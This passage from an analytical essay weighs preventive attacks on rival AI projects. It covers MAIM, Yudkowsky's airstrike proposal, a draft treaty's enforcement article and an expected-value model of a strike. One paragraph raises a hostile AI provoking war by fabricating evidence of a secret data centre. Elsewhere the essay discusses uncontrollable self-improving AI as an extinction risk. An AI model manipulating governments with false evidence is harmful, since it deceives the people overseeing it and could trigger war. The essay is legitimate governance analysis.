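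Under this kind of uncertainty, each side may think the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Several critics say that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a point at which everyone knows sabotage will follow. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line, but they also deny that deterrence needs precise ones. For example, American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. People also obey the law even though courts use vague words such as "reasonable".

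The examples are less helpful than they seem, because a cyberattack that blacked out a country would be obvious to everyone there, while a recursion would take place on computers inside a closed building. Vague terms work in law because a judge can hear both sides and mistakes can be corrected on appeal. The proposed line is also already blurred. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI only assists, but Rendall and colleagues think the world may already be seeing the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because so much AI engineering now depends on AI. A foreign spy would have to work out how much the remaining humans were contributing.

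Abecassis thinks recursive AI self-improvement could take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set an earlier threshold for acting if necessary. An earlier threshold would give states more time, but it would also lead them to act against more projects that would never have become dangerous.

### Promising not to attack

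Mazarr recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that neither side faces a single moment at which it must attack or submit. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

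*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry resilient, because a rival would gain little by attacking an industry that could survive. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower became calmer once its own weapons could survive a first strike.

Whether AI projects should be made resilient to attack depends on which danger is real. Resilience reassures states that mainly fear falling behind, because nobody can knock them out of the competition. But it would also protect an AI system that nobody can control, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable. Mazarr's argument addresses the fear of sudden conquest much better than the fear of extinction.

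Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as the technology itself. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, sets out the variables that push states towards such attacks. Their work raises a dilemma, according to the newsletter Import AI, because telling leaders how completely AI could change the world might persuade them to regulate it or to bomb a rival. People who warn governments about superintelligence should therefore explain both how bad the danger is and what an attack would fail to achieve.

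### Airstrikes to enforce a worldwide ban

In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Governments would shut down the biggest computing clusters, limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as methods improved. They would track every specialised chip sold and would not exempt their own armed forces. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

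Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. But he did mean that the allies should bomb the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them.

Yudkowsky said this so bluntly because he blames both world wars partly on countries' failure to make clear what would cause them to fight. If the allies are certain that a Russian data centre could kill everyone, but Russia thinks they are bluffing, Russia will build it, the allies will bomb it, and both will be surprised by what follows. He notes that a clear warning would be just as important if the allies were wrong about AI, because Russia would still need to know what they believe.

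He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and called his proposal extraordinary. He cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent, although historians still dispute what the raid achieved. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

Critics asked readers to imagine China giving the United States six months to close OpenAI or face airstrikes. The Americans would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite further demands, and they would probably hide their data centres and speed up their research. This is a powerful objection to any one country making such a threat. It is weaker against a coalition that has already given up the same research, because the coalition would be asking only for what its members had accepted themselves, though a proud nuclear power might still refuse.

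Another objection is that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have many other options, including spending enormous sums on safety research and cutting off an outsider's trade and supply of chips. Critics also worried that a hostile AI could provoke governments into war by spreading false evidence of a secret data centre, much as bad intelligence helped to start the war in Iraq.

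### What Article XII would allow

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* defends lawful force in general terms. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Abecassis and three colleagues wrote at MIRI, sets out rules for using it. Under Article XII, a member state may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These actions may range from sabotage to military force, but they must be necessary and proportionate.

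Force must also be a last resort, so the state should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. It may not use force to seize territory or overthrow a government. As soon as security permits, it must explain publicly what it is doing and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, and if it finds that the force was unnecessary or excessive, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

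This is a great improvement on the minister's plan, because everyone would know the rule in advance and the attacker would have to answer for its decision. But the text gives a confident state more freedom than it appears to, because a single member may act without asking anyone first. The unilateralist's curse therefore still applies.

The last-resort condition also has an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A state that fears a superintelligence will nearly always think its situation is time-sensitive. The draft allows 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to provide clarification. Its drafters hope this is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling, but Article XII does not require them to.

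Another problem with the review is that the Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, the states most able to attack, so one of the two would often be judging its own actions. A better rule might require approval from several members before any military action, including some with no advanced AI industry to protect. This would be slower, and a real emergency might not leave enough time, but requiring even two states to have separate evidence would prevent some of the worst mistakes.

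### A state that never signed

Article XII applies to every country, whether or not it has joined. It refers to outsiders acting "in violation of" the agreement, but a country can't violate a treaty it never accepted. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ordinarily creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so members can't use a treaty to give themselves enforcement powers over that state.

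The draft treaty appeals to self-defence. But signing a treaty does not give states a right to defend themselves against a reckless superintelligence project. It can only regulate how they use any such right they already have. The signatories would also have a weak legal case for self-defence, because an accident is not an armed attack under the UN Charter.

The Security Council could give governments a stronger legal basis for acting against a rival AI project, since its binding decisions apply to every UN member. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still faced UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. But a permanent member such as Russia could veto any action against its own project.

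The best moral argument for using force against an outsider that never agreed to the treaty is that the people whose lives it is risking never agreed to the research. A factory owner who poisons a river can't complain that he never agreed to the rules against it. This argument seems right if the danger is real, but the coalition has to show that it is, and a breach of the treaty's limits would not be proof. The draft treaty would forbid training an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and DeepSeek had already used about four times as many to train its R1 model. Another model trained with that much computation would break the limit without threatening anyone's life.

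The rule would also have to be one that outsiders could reasonably accept. One critic of Yudkowsky's proposal imagined foreigners bombing Uganda for trying to develop an AI that could cure a local disease. The draft avoids the worst of this by allowing specialised medical AI and small training runs, and its drafters suggest offering new members access to AI infrastructure. But outsiders would still have no vote, and the two strongest AI powers would run the Council. A coalition claiming authority over everyone would have a better case if it gave outsiders some say.

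A country that joined the agreement and then left would have less reason to object. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving, and it would have agreed beforehand that Article XII would still apply to it afterwards.

### A nuclear power decides whether to strike

Suppose the minister's country and its rival both have nuclear weapons. The country's intelligence service reports that the rival's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly with almost no human help. The service thinks the report has a 50% chance of being right, and the minister wants to attack.

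Rendall and colleagues doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over AI, but they point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk over AI.

This calculation of the attack's expected effects uses invented estimates. If the report is true, there is a 40% chance that the AI will kill everyone. An attack would remove only a tenth of that risk, because the rival would keep its scientists and other laboratories are close behind. Given the 50% chance that the report is true, the attack would reduce the overall risk by 2 percentage points, saving 160 million expected lives. But the rival would resume work secretly and in a hurry, which would raise the risk by half a point,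 or 40 million expected lives. The attack also carries a 3% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, an expected loss of another 60 million. On these estimates, the attack would save a net 60 million expected lives.

The minister may be too confident in a report of a runaway AI, even if it comes from a good intelligence service. Suppose a service looks for a runaway AI on 1,000 occasions, and one exists on 50 of them. The service detects it on 40 of those 50, but also raises a false alarm on 95 of the other 950, or a tenth. Only 40 of its 135 reports are true, or about 30%. If a second service of the same quality reaches the same conclusion from separate evidence, the probability rises to about 77%. It stays at 30% if the second service is only repeating what the first one told it, as happened with Curveball's stories about Iraq.

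An attack might also make the government more willing to attack again. Suppose it creates a 50% chance of one later attack, based on a report that is only 5% likely to be true. That later attack would prevent 16 million expected deaths but cause 100 million, a net loss of 84 million lives. A 50% chance of that loss reduces the expected gain from the original attack by 42 million lives, from 60 million to 18 million.

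| What changes | Expected lives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 million saved |
| The report is 30% likely to be true | 46 million lost |
| The report is 77% likely to be true | 104 million saved |
| The chance of nuclear war is 4% per attack | 12 million lost |
| The chance of nuclear war is 10% per attack | 192 million lost |
| A later attack on weak evidence is certain | 24 million lost |
| The attack removes 5% of the danger | 66 million lost |
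| The attack removes 50% of the danger | 690 million saved |

The last two rows matter most. On these figures, an attack that removed half the danger would be worth making if the chance of nuclear war was at most 26%. If it removed only a tenth, the limit would be 3.6%. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a nuclear exchange therefore makes more sense for a coalition that has stopped all the other projects than for one state attacking one rival. Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war precisely enough to tell 3% from 4%. Kennedy reportedly thought the odds during the Cuban crisis had been between one in three and even, while others have put them far lower.

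People who give great weight to future generations may care less about a war that humanity survives. If they count only extinction, they should favour the attack, because it lowers the risk by about 1.35 points. But if the rival's secrecy and haste added 1.5 points instead of half a point, each attack would do more harm, and the total risk of extinction would rise slightly. A nuclear war would also leave the survivors with weaker institutions for controlling AI, which this calculation does not include.

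Past strikes on weapons research are little help with these estimates, because nearly all of them hit countries without nuclear weapons. At least one American analyst has argued that Washington should consider striking Chinese data centres if China were about to reach AGI first. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a government at war may treat commercial computing as a military target. But they are weak evidence about the minister's plan, because the war had already begun, neither host country had nuclear weapons, the sites belonged to a cloud business, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop dangerous research.

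The minister's authority would come from one country, but the action would risk the lives of people in many others, most of whom have no vote in the minister's country. Article XII would provide a rule and a review, but only if enough countries had joined the agreement before the crisis. If the minister's government was running a similar project, it would also have to stop that project before it could credibly claim to be protecting humanity.

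The length of a recursion may determine whether anything milder than an attack could work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months, which would give the two governments time to talk. If it takes days, even an attack may come too late. The case for attacking without talking is strongest in between, when there is time to plan an operation but not to arrange an inspection. The minister would have to know that the project was in this narrow period.

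### Calling the rival first

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement included this.

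None of this limits anyone's research, and neither side has announced inspections of the other's laboratories. An incident channel could still be very useful to the minister. The government could use it to tell its rival what it had seen, ask for an explanation, and offer to pause its own most advanced project while experts from both countries examined the evidence. Doing so might reveal an intelligence source, and the rival might lie to gain time.

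The call would not need to be very likely to succeed. Suppose it had a one-in-five chance of producing a pause that both sides could verify, and the pause would remove half the danger. On the same estimates as before, the call would lower the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, as much as the attack would before counting the harm the attack would do. If the call failed, the government could still consider force, although the rival would have had time to prepare.

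Rendall and colleagues see some reason to expect a sensible answer, because China has not, at least in public, obviously talked or acted as though it were racing to superintelligence. They think the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, some of whom profit from it. They also suggest that the United States and China could work together on AI safety research even if other agreements fail, so that whoever builds a superintelligence first has a better chance of controlling it. Scientists who had worked together for a year might also be able to tell the minister whether the report was true.
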